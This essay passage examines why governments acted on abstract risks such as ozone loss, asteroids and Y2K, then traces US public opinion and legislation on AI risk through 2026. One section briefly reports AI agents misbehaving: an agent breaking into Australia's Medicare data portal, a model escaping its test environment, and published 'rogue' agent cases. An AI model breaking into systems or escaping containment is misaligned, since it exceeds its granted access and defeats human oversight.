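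## Abstract risks that governments did act on

Hazard B, like chronic poverty, gives reporters nothing to film, but that doesn't always keep a danger off the agenda. Governments have several times prepared for disasters that hadn't happened yet, sometimes with little public alarm.

### The argument in four steps

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener gave the case for pessimism a name in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), a play on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource by overusing it. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, had already applied similar reasoning to climate change, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, to threats to civilisation. Combined, their argument runs as follows:

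1. Very rare catastrophes leave people no examples to recall.
2. Without examples, people feel little worry.
3. Without worry, they give the danger no priority.
4. Without public priority, governments do not act.

Abstract risks, nearly by definition, have few examples that people remember. Yudkowsky notes that a volcanic eruption about 75,000 years ago may have left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before writing existed. Protection can also make examples rarer. He adds that dams and levees make floods less frequent, so people take fewer precautions and average yearly damage can rise.

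Most of the support for the next two steps comes from Weber, who argues that fear and worry are what move people to protect themselves, and that personal experience produces worry more reliably than statistics do. But one of her own examples suggests that a statistic can also frighten people when it concerns their own child. Some parents refuse a childhood vaccine after reading that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure, although few of them can have seen a case.

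Wiener's version includes numbing by large numbers and also weak legal deterrence, a cause of neglect unrelated to feelings. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* explains that the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking a global catastrophe, because the catastrophe would wipe out the company's assets and perhaps the courts as well.

Each of the four steps is a tendency, and if each held 80% of the time, the whole chain would lead from a rare catastrophe to official neglect only 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). The last step is also the least tested, because Weber's evidence comes mostly from individuals such as students and farmers. She acknowledges that scientists rely more on analysis than the public does, and governments employ many scientists.

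### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs, and no doctor could trace a patient's skin cancer to it. Even so, many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the federal government banned CFCs from most of them.

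This is better evidence against the second step than against the fourth, because the public did worry. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar later argued that people found the danger easy to grasp because they could picture harmful rays getting through a shield. They already feared cancer, too.

The international treaty is harder to interpret. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, and satellite images soon showed what became known as the ozone hole. The Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs, followed in September 1987. Conclusive evidence that CFCs had caused the hole came only after the signing, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, played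 down the hole's influence on the talks. The hole could still have influenced the politicians who had to approve the treaty.

Cheap remedies probably mattered at least as much as the image. Manufacturers already had other propellants for spray cans. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought controls for years but supported international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The EPA estimated that the benefits of limits to Americans would be more than a hundred times the cost. Climate change has since had plenty of striking images and nearly as much expert agreement, but replacing fossil fuels is a far bigger job than replacing spray-can propellants.

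### Asteroids

Asteroids are a better test of the fourth step, because hardly anybody has demanded protection from them. In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study how to find asteroids that might hit the Earth. Four years later astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. That week a House committee asked NASA for a plan to catalogue dangerous objects near the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, a target it reached a few years late.

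The comet was only a partial example of the danger, because it struck an uninhabited planet. Otherwise the work depended on a few astronomers, an office at NASA and some interested members of Congress, notably George Brown, who chaired the House science committee. A 2005 law named after him, rather than after a victim, ordered a search for smaller asteroids.

The search was also cheap, at a few million dollars a year. Astronomers in the 1990s estimated that an object big enough to disrupt the global climate strikes about once in 500,000 years. If it killed 1.5 billion people, the expected toll would be 3,000 deaths a year, 300 times that of Hazard B. NASA found most of the large asteroids and established that none of them was on course to hit the Earth in the coming century, which removed most of the estimated risk without any need to deflect an asteroid.

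Public events may have helped later. In 2013 an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring about 1,500 people. NASA's budget for finding asteroids doubled to $40 million the next year, but it had already grown fivefold between 2009 and 2012. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to test for the first time whether it could deflect one.

Governments have done much less about the parts of asteroid defense that require commitments to each other. According to *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, no international body has the power to decide how to respond to an incoming asteroid, and no country has to help another deflect one. A country that tried and failed would have to pay for any damage on the ground, even if it had done nothing wrong. Astronomers at first gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and Kendal (2026), in *Enabling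 Planetary Defense*, takes this as a reminder that agreements should be in place before they are needed.

### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900 and might get ages, interest payments or expiry dates wrong. Specialists had been warning about this since the 1970s, with little effect. Serious repair work began in the mid-1990s, and in February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to coordinate it. US federal agencies spent more than $8 billion, and companies spent many times that.

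Nobody had lived through a Y2K failure, but engineers could produce one by setting a test machine's clock forward. That made the danger concrete to the people who had to fix the problem, whatever the public thought. Companies also had their own reason to pay for repairs, since they would face the breakdowns and lawsuits.

The Y2K deadline removed the usual incentive against prevention. Hazard B will probably strike under a later government, but officials who expected to be in office on 1 January 2000 knew they would be blamed for any failures. By 1999 there was a lot of alarming press coverage, but much of the repair work was already under way, and by that December few Americans told pollsters they expected major problems.

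Little went wrong when the year changed to 2000, although a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Critics concluded that most of the money spent on preparation had been wasted, because countries that prepared late, such as Italy, also had few failures. One reply is that those countries used software that suppliers had already repaired for everyone. Both sides may be partly right, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the repairs.

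### What did the work

| | Ozone | Asteroids | Year 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image or metaphor | A shield, later with a hole in it | Craters, and the marks on Jupiter | Little, outside the test room |
| Remedy | Cheap for spray cans, affordable for most other uses | Cheap, for the search | Expensive, but owners had reason to pay |
| Deadline | None | None | Fixed and known to everyone |
| Expert agreement | Partial in 1978, much stronger by 1987 | Strong | Strong on the cause, weak on how bad it would be |
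| Official constituency | Environmental agencies and atmospheric scientists | NASA and a few members of Congress | Auditors, regulators and computer departments |

The asteroid search and the computer repairs show that the fourth step is not a general rule. In both cases, specialists in or close to government could describe the danger precisely and say what to do about it. Neither case required a government to impose large costs on an unwilling industry for the benefit of strangers. The ozone treaty came closer to requiring that, but the public was worried and a manufacturer had changed its position. The fourth step may therefore still hold for dangers that are expensive to prevent.

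These three cases are also successes picked from an unknown number of warnings, so they can't show how often a small group of specialists persuades governments to act.

### *The Day After*

Nuclear war had plenty of public attention, and many people believe that a film supplied the example it lacked. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, in which a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City and the survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas, slowly die. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, and conservatives feared the film would cause mass hysteria.

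There is a psychological reason to expect a large effect. Yudkowsky suggests that people recall films as if they were historical cases, even though they know the events are fictional. He regards this as a source of error, because scriptwriters add details to make a good story, and each added detail makes a forecast less likely to be right.

The audience was calmer than either side had expected, and hotlines for distressed viewers stayed mostly quiet. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. They also checked how many people contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform views on weapons or nuclear war, and it started no new movement. The only surprise was that support for President Reagan rose. The survey also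 found no change in support for a freeze, according to Overpeck.

Support for a freeze had little room to grow, however, because as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured one in 1982. Fear of war may also have passed its peak. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell found that expectations of nuclear war were highest in 1982 and were falling by the time the film appeared.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, got a different result using different questions. They interviewed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the later interviews, nuclear war was more salient to people and more of them intended to try to prevent it, especially if they had watched the film. But they were also less confident that their efforts would help, and had less desire to survive a war.

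These results are consistent with the telephone survey, because a person can think about nuclear war more often without changing their mind about a freeze. They are weaker evidence that the film caused the changes. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched it, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the publicity. But the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, and that could have had the same effect. The study also measured intentions, which people often don't act on.

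### Reagan and the film

Reagan saw the film *The Day After* at Camp David more than a month before the public did. In his diary entry for 10 October 1983, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". In an article also called *The Day After*, Craig (2023) counts the film among the events that autumn that led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

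The depression is well documented, but the reversal is harder to trace to the film. Gizmodo reports that Reagan thought the film supported his existing policy. Two days after the broadcast, he said that people had learned nothing new from it and that his government's policies were meant to prevent such a war. He went ahead and deployed new missiles in Europe, and Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. In his memoirs, Reagan connected the film with his belief that nobody could win a nuclear war, but he had already expressed that belief in a radio address in April 1982.

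Reagan did take a softer tone towards the Soviet Union in January 1984, but the film was not the only thing that could have influenced him. In early November 1983 the Soviet military had come close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a real attack. Reagan's diary page for 18 November also records a briefing by his defence secretary and his most senior general. The treaty that removed the European missiles came in December 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow, and would be hard to explain without him.

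### The memory of Hiroshima

One objection to citing *The Day After* as proof that fiction can make an abstract risk matter is that nuclear war wasn't abstract. Trippenbach and colleagues credit the film with changing both opinion and policy, which is more than most of the audience research supports. But they point out that nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and that millions of people alive in 1983 remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. Campaigners could draw on those memories, but no one has memories of a takeover by machines.

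This objection is fair, and it applies even more to the early treaties than to the film. When governments agreed to stop most nuclear tests in 1963, researchers had already found fallout from the tests in children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis had happened less than a year earlier. Still, Americans under 38 in 1983 had been born after the war, and the surveys Fiske reviewed suggest that Hiroshima had not given most Americans a clear picture of nuclear war.

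### When neglect is reasonable

Low attention to a risk is a failure only if the risk deserves more. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI killing everyone is too unlikely to rank with pandemics and nuclear war, given that governments can pass only so many laws a year. They compare the case for prioritizing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so by that reasoning any story about extinction would outrank every other problem. They cite asteroids as an example of sensible restraint, since societies spend little to guard against a disaster that probably won't happen.

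But the case for the asteroid search rested on an estimated probability and a finite number of deaths, not an infinite loss, and it justified a modest budget. A danger can deserve a few million dollars and a committee's time without being a global priority. Richards and colleagues accept some research into unlikely extinctions, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

Governments have less reason to ignore a risk when experts disagree about its probability than when everyone agrees the probability is low. If the high estimate might be right, the first money is often best spent on finding out whether it is, as it was with asteroids.

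It is harder to know whether there will be a warning. Richards and colleagues expect several checkpoints before an AI could threaten humanity, such as the full automation of mining and manufacturing, at which people could step in. If they are right, waiting would do little harm. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* makes the general counterargument that societies can't learn by trial and error if the first error might destroy them. The amount of warning depends on the hazard. The ozone hole surprised the scientists who studied it, yet there was still time to act. People would probably detect a large asteroid years ahead if they were looking for it.

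Vivid warnings can also do harm. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the American government guarded particular targets against "movie-plot" attacks at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. Weber worries that people who take one precaution tend to stop there because it relieves their anxiety. Argentine farmers who could store grain, for instance, were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, although they may have needed those things less. Protection can also create danger, because a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

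These are good reasons to be careful about how to warn people and what to ask for, but they don't justify ignoring a well-supported danger. The asteroid search, for example, addressed such a danger and frightened almost nobody.

The outcome also doesn't settle whether a government was right to act. In an experiment Yudkowsky describes, people judged whether a city should have paid someone to watch a drawbridge that might cause a flood. When they knew only what the city had known at the time, 24% thought the risk justified a precaution. When they also knew that a flood had followed, 57% called the city negligent, and telling them to ignore the outcome made no difference. Because little went wrong at New Year 2000, people may have made the opposite mistake and concluded that the precautions had been unnecessary.

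Psychology can't settle whether a risk is real either. Yudkowsky's list of biases is partly an answer to people who ask why so few are acting on an existential risk if it is real. The answer is reasonable, but people could have all those biases about a danger that doesn't exist. The estimate of one large impact every 500,000 years came from counting craters and asteroids, and it would have been the same if everyone had been terrified of asteroids.

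## AI risk in public opinion and law since 2023

Most Americans say AI could endanger humanity, while hardly anyone worries about asteroids. Yet the United States has only a few strong AI laws, which suggests that a lack of public worry is not the main obstacle for abstract risks. The best known of these laws protect young people from chatbots and fake images. Voters still rank AI far below the cost of living.

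### Belief in the danger

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, CNA reports. The share was about the same in August 2025. In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, 61% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation. The wording and sample changed over time, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a trend.

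Unease about AI in general rose between 2022 and 2023, when the share of adults in Pew surveys who felt more concerned than excited about its growing use went from 38% to 52%. The share was still 50% in 2025. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the jump.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

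The 62% depends heavily on the word "could". Someone who thinks the chance of losing control is 1% and someone who thinks it is 60% can both agree that it could happen. Someone who moved from the first view to the second would still give the same answer, so a steady figure doesn't prove that worry has stayed the same.

### Five ways to ask about priority

AI looks much less important when pollsters ask people to weigh it against other issues. The table compares answers about AI with answers about the economy in five questions from 2026.

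| Question | Poll | AI | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it very important to your vote? | Pew, before the midterms | 44% | 84% |
| Should it be a high priority for the next Congress? | AP-NORC, October | About 40% (new AI laws) | About 80% (living costs) |
| Is it one of the most important issues for your vote? | AP-NORC, October | 35% | 85% |
| What one issue should candidates talk about? | Pew, July | 2% (technology or AI) | 27% |
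| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup, April to October | 1% or less (computers or technology) | 28–38% (April to September) |

The figure for new AI laws comes from the National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, and the 35% from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The difference between 35% and Pew's 44% does not necessarily mean that interest was falling, because Pew surveyed registered voters while AP-NORC's figure covers all adults, and a person can call an issue very important without counting it among the most important.

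The last two questions let people answer in their own words, and almost nobody mentions AI. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI, so the answers under computers and technology may include other complaints. In the December 2025 survey of 1,146 adults behind AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), people could list up to five problems for the government to work on, which made it easier for lesser issues to appear. AI was still not among the ten most common answers, which included poverty, hunger and homelessness.

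How important AI appears in a poll also depends partly on whether the pollster lists it as an answer. In July, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked half its sample an open-ended question about candidates and gave the other half five issues to choose from, plus "other". AI was not one of the five. Healthcare rose from 4% without the list to 19% with it, while only 3% of people wrote in an issue that Pew did not sort into a named category.

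Other issues also score low on these questions. When Pew's respondents used their own words, 2% named crime, the same as technology and AI, and 1% each named education, the environment and poverty. Only half the sample answered this way, and 2% of that half is about 36 people, so a one-point difference means little. Crime has victims and culprits whom anyone can picture, yet no more people named it than named technology and AI. This is evidence against abstractness as the main reason few people name AI first. In 2026 high prices and a war with Iran left little room for any other issue.

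Congressional staff seem to have expected AI to matter little to voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that when senior staffers were asked in April to choose three issues that would matter most to voters in November, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centres. A legislator who relied on such advice would have seen little electoral reward in an AI bill, however voters answered poll questions about humanity's future.

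### Jobs, weapons and party

More voters worry about AI's threat to work than about its threat to human survival. In the October poll, 84% called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. But in a Gallup survey, only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). As in the earlier surveys on AI and work, people expect the harm to fall mostly on others.

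Fear of losing work to AI has led to few laws. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI but would not limit them. No single event marks when a technology takes over a profession's work, and there is no agreed remedy. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control what happened.

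Voters became warier of AI in war. In October, 57% said the government should not use AI to choose targets for a military strike, up from 49% in August 2025. This shift was larger than any in their views on human survival, perhaps because the country was at war.

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do on nearly every measure. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious in September. In the Pew Research Center survey before the midterms, 54% of voters backing Democrats called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. Part of that gap is not specific to AI, because voters backing Democrats gave higher ratings to 12 of Pew's 16 issues. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that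 Gallup found the same tendency in October.

Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 policy areas, and AI was the only one on which a majority (51%) agreed with neither party. The next highest figure was 33%, for the budget deficit. A party could gain by taking up an issue its rival has not claimed, or it could decide that voters who can't tell the parties apart on AI won't base their vote on it.

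### Elliston Berry and the Take It Down Act

Congress did little about AI's risks to jobs or human survival, but it passed a law on fake sexual images with almost no opposition. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used AI to turn an ordinary photo of her into fake nudes, which spread on Snapchat. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Berry appeared with Cruz to promote the bill, and he often said that the images had stayed online for nearly nine months, until he intervened with Snapchat.

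The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after the victim asks. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

Sponsors have a reason to say that a victim inspired them, so their speeches alone prove little. The text of the law supports Cruz's account, because the 48-hour rule addresses the delay that Berry's family faced. But Klobuchar had worked on earlier bills against such images, Melania Trump campaigned for this one, and large technology companies endorsed it.

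A rival bill failed even though its sponsors could cite a much more famous victim. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media, and senators cited her when they introduced the DEFIANCE Act that month. The bill would have let victims sue the people who made or shared such images. The Senate passed it that July, but the session ended without a House vote.

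### Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and the chatbot bills

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Three months later, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion" chatbots. Padilla cited the boy's death in his announcements, and Garcia campaigned with him.

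Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August over his conversations with ChatGPT. The state senate had passed SB 243 by then, so Raine's death could only have helped the bill through its last stages, while Setzer's could have prompted it. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Raine's case, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October.

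The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. Legislators had removed stronger provisions, including a ban on reward techniques that keep people using a chatbot. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless a company could show that its chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said the bill might end up banning minors from using the technology altogether.

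The same governor considered both bills after the same deaths. Publicity about the victims may explain why California legislated on chatbots at all, but it can't explain why only the milder bill became law.

Garcia and Adam's father testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued. The following month Hawley and a Democratic senator, Richard Blumenthal, introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Bereaved parents joined them at the announcement, but Hawley's statement opened with the statistic that more than 70% of American children were using such products.

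None of these measures would do much about a system that escapes human control. A company could fully follow the rules on break reminders and image removal while training a much more dangerous model.

### Catastrophe laws without a victim

State legislators have passed laws about AI catastrophes without a victim to name them after. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

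Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, presented the bill as a way to carry out the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, a similar law sponsored by Alex Bores in the state assembly.

A small group of interested legislators coordinated some of this work. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes how Bores set up a private chat in which nine legislators from seven states compared bill drafts and what lobbyists had told them. Bores and his co-sponsor dropped the RAISE Act's section on outside audits, which they thought had become too weak. The other members feared companies would treat the weakened section as the most any state could ask for.

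This resembles the asteroid search, which also depended on a few specialists and committed politicians. It is good evidence that legislators can act on an AI danger before anyone has died from it. But the two laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and Newsom had rejected the version that would have required more. The group chat had no Republican members, so it would have less influence in the many states that Republicans govern.

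### Data centres as a local issue

Most people have never seen a frontier AI model being trained, but some can see a data centre where this might happen. Data centres use large amounts of electricity and can be noisy. They also need planning permission, so residents can attend a meeting about the project and hold a specific official responsible for the decision.

Supporting a local data centre seems politically risky. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who back building data centres nearby, while 8% like them. Among voters who backed Republicans, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. EconoTimes reports Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at the university, as saying that public acceptance of AI is tested when it takes up a physical location.

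In Gallup's October survey, 30% of voters rated data centre construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 50% each for the economy and healthcare. Climate change came last of the 11 issues at 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

In exit polls at the November 2026 midterms, more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and about nine in ten said the same of government corruption. When they had to pick one issue from a list, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026).

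Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns, and both won. That doesn't show the issue won them votes. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway in a year when the president was unpopular.

In November 2025, Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's utilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that Georgia Power's charges had gone up six times in two years, to about $175 a month for a typical household. Some of those voters were presumably angry about data centres, but higher bills would have given them reason to vote the same way if a steelworks had been using the power.

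Still, the opposition is partly about AI itself, as well as noise and bills. CBS found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good also tended to oppose data centres locally. People who distrust AI but see no other way to influence it can object at a planning meeting. Blocking one data centre does little to reduce existential risk, since the company can build elsewhere. A national pause in construction, which candidates from both parties urged during the campaign, might slow AI development, but its supporters have several other reasons to want one.

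### The incidents and the resignation of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested whether a focusing event can move an abstract risk up the agenda. In June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. By August a model had escaped from its test environment in the Hugging Face incident. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

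These incidents killed nobody and lacked much else that makes a disaster focus attention. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach only in September, about three months late, so officials and the public did not face it together as it happened. The prime minister called the breach completely unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor. Even so, Australia was planning tougher rules by November (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November 2026).

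In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to issue 81 of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, though the centre campaigns on the subject and may notice such a surge more readily than others. Many scientists had given the same warning in 2023, but now someone had given up a job over it, at a time when the heads of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

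The surge did not show up in the main measures of opinion. Reuters/Ipsos polled voters in the days after that September and found that about as many feared for humankind as a year earlier, with a margin of error of two points. Gallup's figure for computers and technology stayed at 1% or below in October. Terrorism, by contrast, had risen sharply on the same list within a month of the September 2001 attacks.

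News coverage may have reached people who were already interested. *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (KSAT, 2026), an Associated Press report on the October AP-NORC poll, covered prices, healthcare, the war, crime and immigration. It did not mention AI, although the poll had asked about it.

Congress paid more attention than the public did. By 4 December its members had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal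 safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three had become law. That is weak evidence that the events failed, because only about three months had passed since September, and members of Congress were away campaigning for part of that time. The Superfund law passed about two years after the first national alarm over Love Canal. The events were also not the only cause of the proposals, since Trahan's revised an earlier bill. The events of 2026 may have given existing ideas a better hearing, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

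### Action that did not wait for voters

The federal government's most forceful step came before most of this publicity. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

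Voters had not asked for the export controls, at least not in numbers a poll could detect. Officials already had the legal power to restrict exports, so they could act without a new law or a public campaign. The controls are strong evidence that governments can act on AI before the public makes it a priority. They are much weaker evidence that officials took existential risk seriously, because export controls exist to protect national security and governments can use them against much smaller dangers.

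The administration got little credit for the June order. In October, 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said it had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all. Some may never have heard of the order. Others may have been judging Trump by his public opposition to a slowdown, or by the agreement he announced in late September, in which six AI companies accepted safety principles, including work with independent auditors. CNA notes that the agreement stated no consequences for a company that broke those principles.

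### Money from the industry

Opposition from AI companies and their investors is a simpler explanation for why broad support for regulation has produced so little of it. In the October poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules. But according to Axios, campaign groups were spending record amounts to defeat state candidates who favoured tougher laws. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Monique Priestley, a state representative in Vermont, told Axios that one or two people in a legislature are often alone in facing some of the biggest companies in the world.

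This explanation fits the record on named victims fairly well. Large technology companies supported the Take It Down Act, which passed almost unanimously. They opposed Bauer-Kahan's chatbot bill, which failed even though its supporters could cite the same teenagers' deaths as supporters of Padilla's bill. Much of the industry fiercely opposed SB 1047, and its milder successor became law. On this evidence, a sympathetic victim gets a bill onto the agenda, and the affected companies strongly influence what it contains.

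The industry does not always win. Many technology companies wanted a ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove it, argued that states had to be free to protect children and artists. The industry is also divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

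Lobbying and low salience also reinforce each other. A legislator who expects few people to vote based on AI risks little by pleasing a donor. The two explanations would be easier to separate if voters came to rank AI among their top concerns while the companies kept spending at current levels.

### AI beside terrorism, crime and poverty

"AI risk" covers dangers as different from each other as crime and poverty. The table separates two present harms from existential risk and uses the same points of comparison as the earlier table on terrorism, crime and poverty.

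| | Harm to young people | Data centres | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll | Several publicised deaths, total unknown | Higher bills, noise, demand for land and water | None so far, and estimates vary enormously |
| News coverage | Lawsuits and hearings, each with its own story | Local disputes and elections | Warnings, resignations and incidents without deaths |
| Salience | No separate figure | 30% "extremely important" to vote | No separate figure |
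| Laws | Take It Down Act, SB 243 | Calls for a pause in building | SB 53, RAISE Act, three federal proposals |
| Victims | Named children with campaigning parents | Whole neighbourhoods | Everyone, and nobody in particular |
| Culprit | A company or a classmate | A developer, and the official who approves the site | Companies, a rival country or the machine itself |
| Political weight | Parents of every class | Residents who vote locally | Nearly everyone is exposed, but few vote on it |

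Among AI risks, harm to young people most resembles crime as a public issue. Each case has a beginning, a victim and someone to blame, and parents who have never met the family can imagine it happening to their own child. As with crime, these cases have also led to laws, with grieving parents appearing alongside the legislators who sponsor them.

As a political issue, job loss from AI is closer to poverty. It would probably be gradual, most people expect it to happen to someone else, and a worker who loses a job to AI may be told to retrain. But poor people have little political influence, while AI also threatens the jobs of lawyers, programmers and others whom politicians listen to. If many of them lost their jobs at about the same time, politicians might respond much faster than they have to poverty.

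Existential risk, like terrorism, threatens rich and poor equally, which helps it gain policy attention. But after the September 11 attacks, US officials feared being blamed for a second attack, whereas no official has yet had to answer for an AI catastrophe. A limited AI disaster could create the same fear, if it left time to act. The incidents of 2026 did not create it, because the systems involved did little lasting damage and most voters never had to decide whom to hold responsible.
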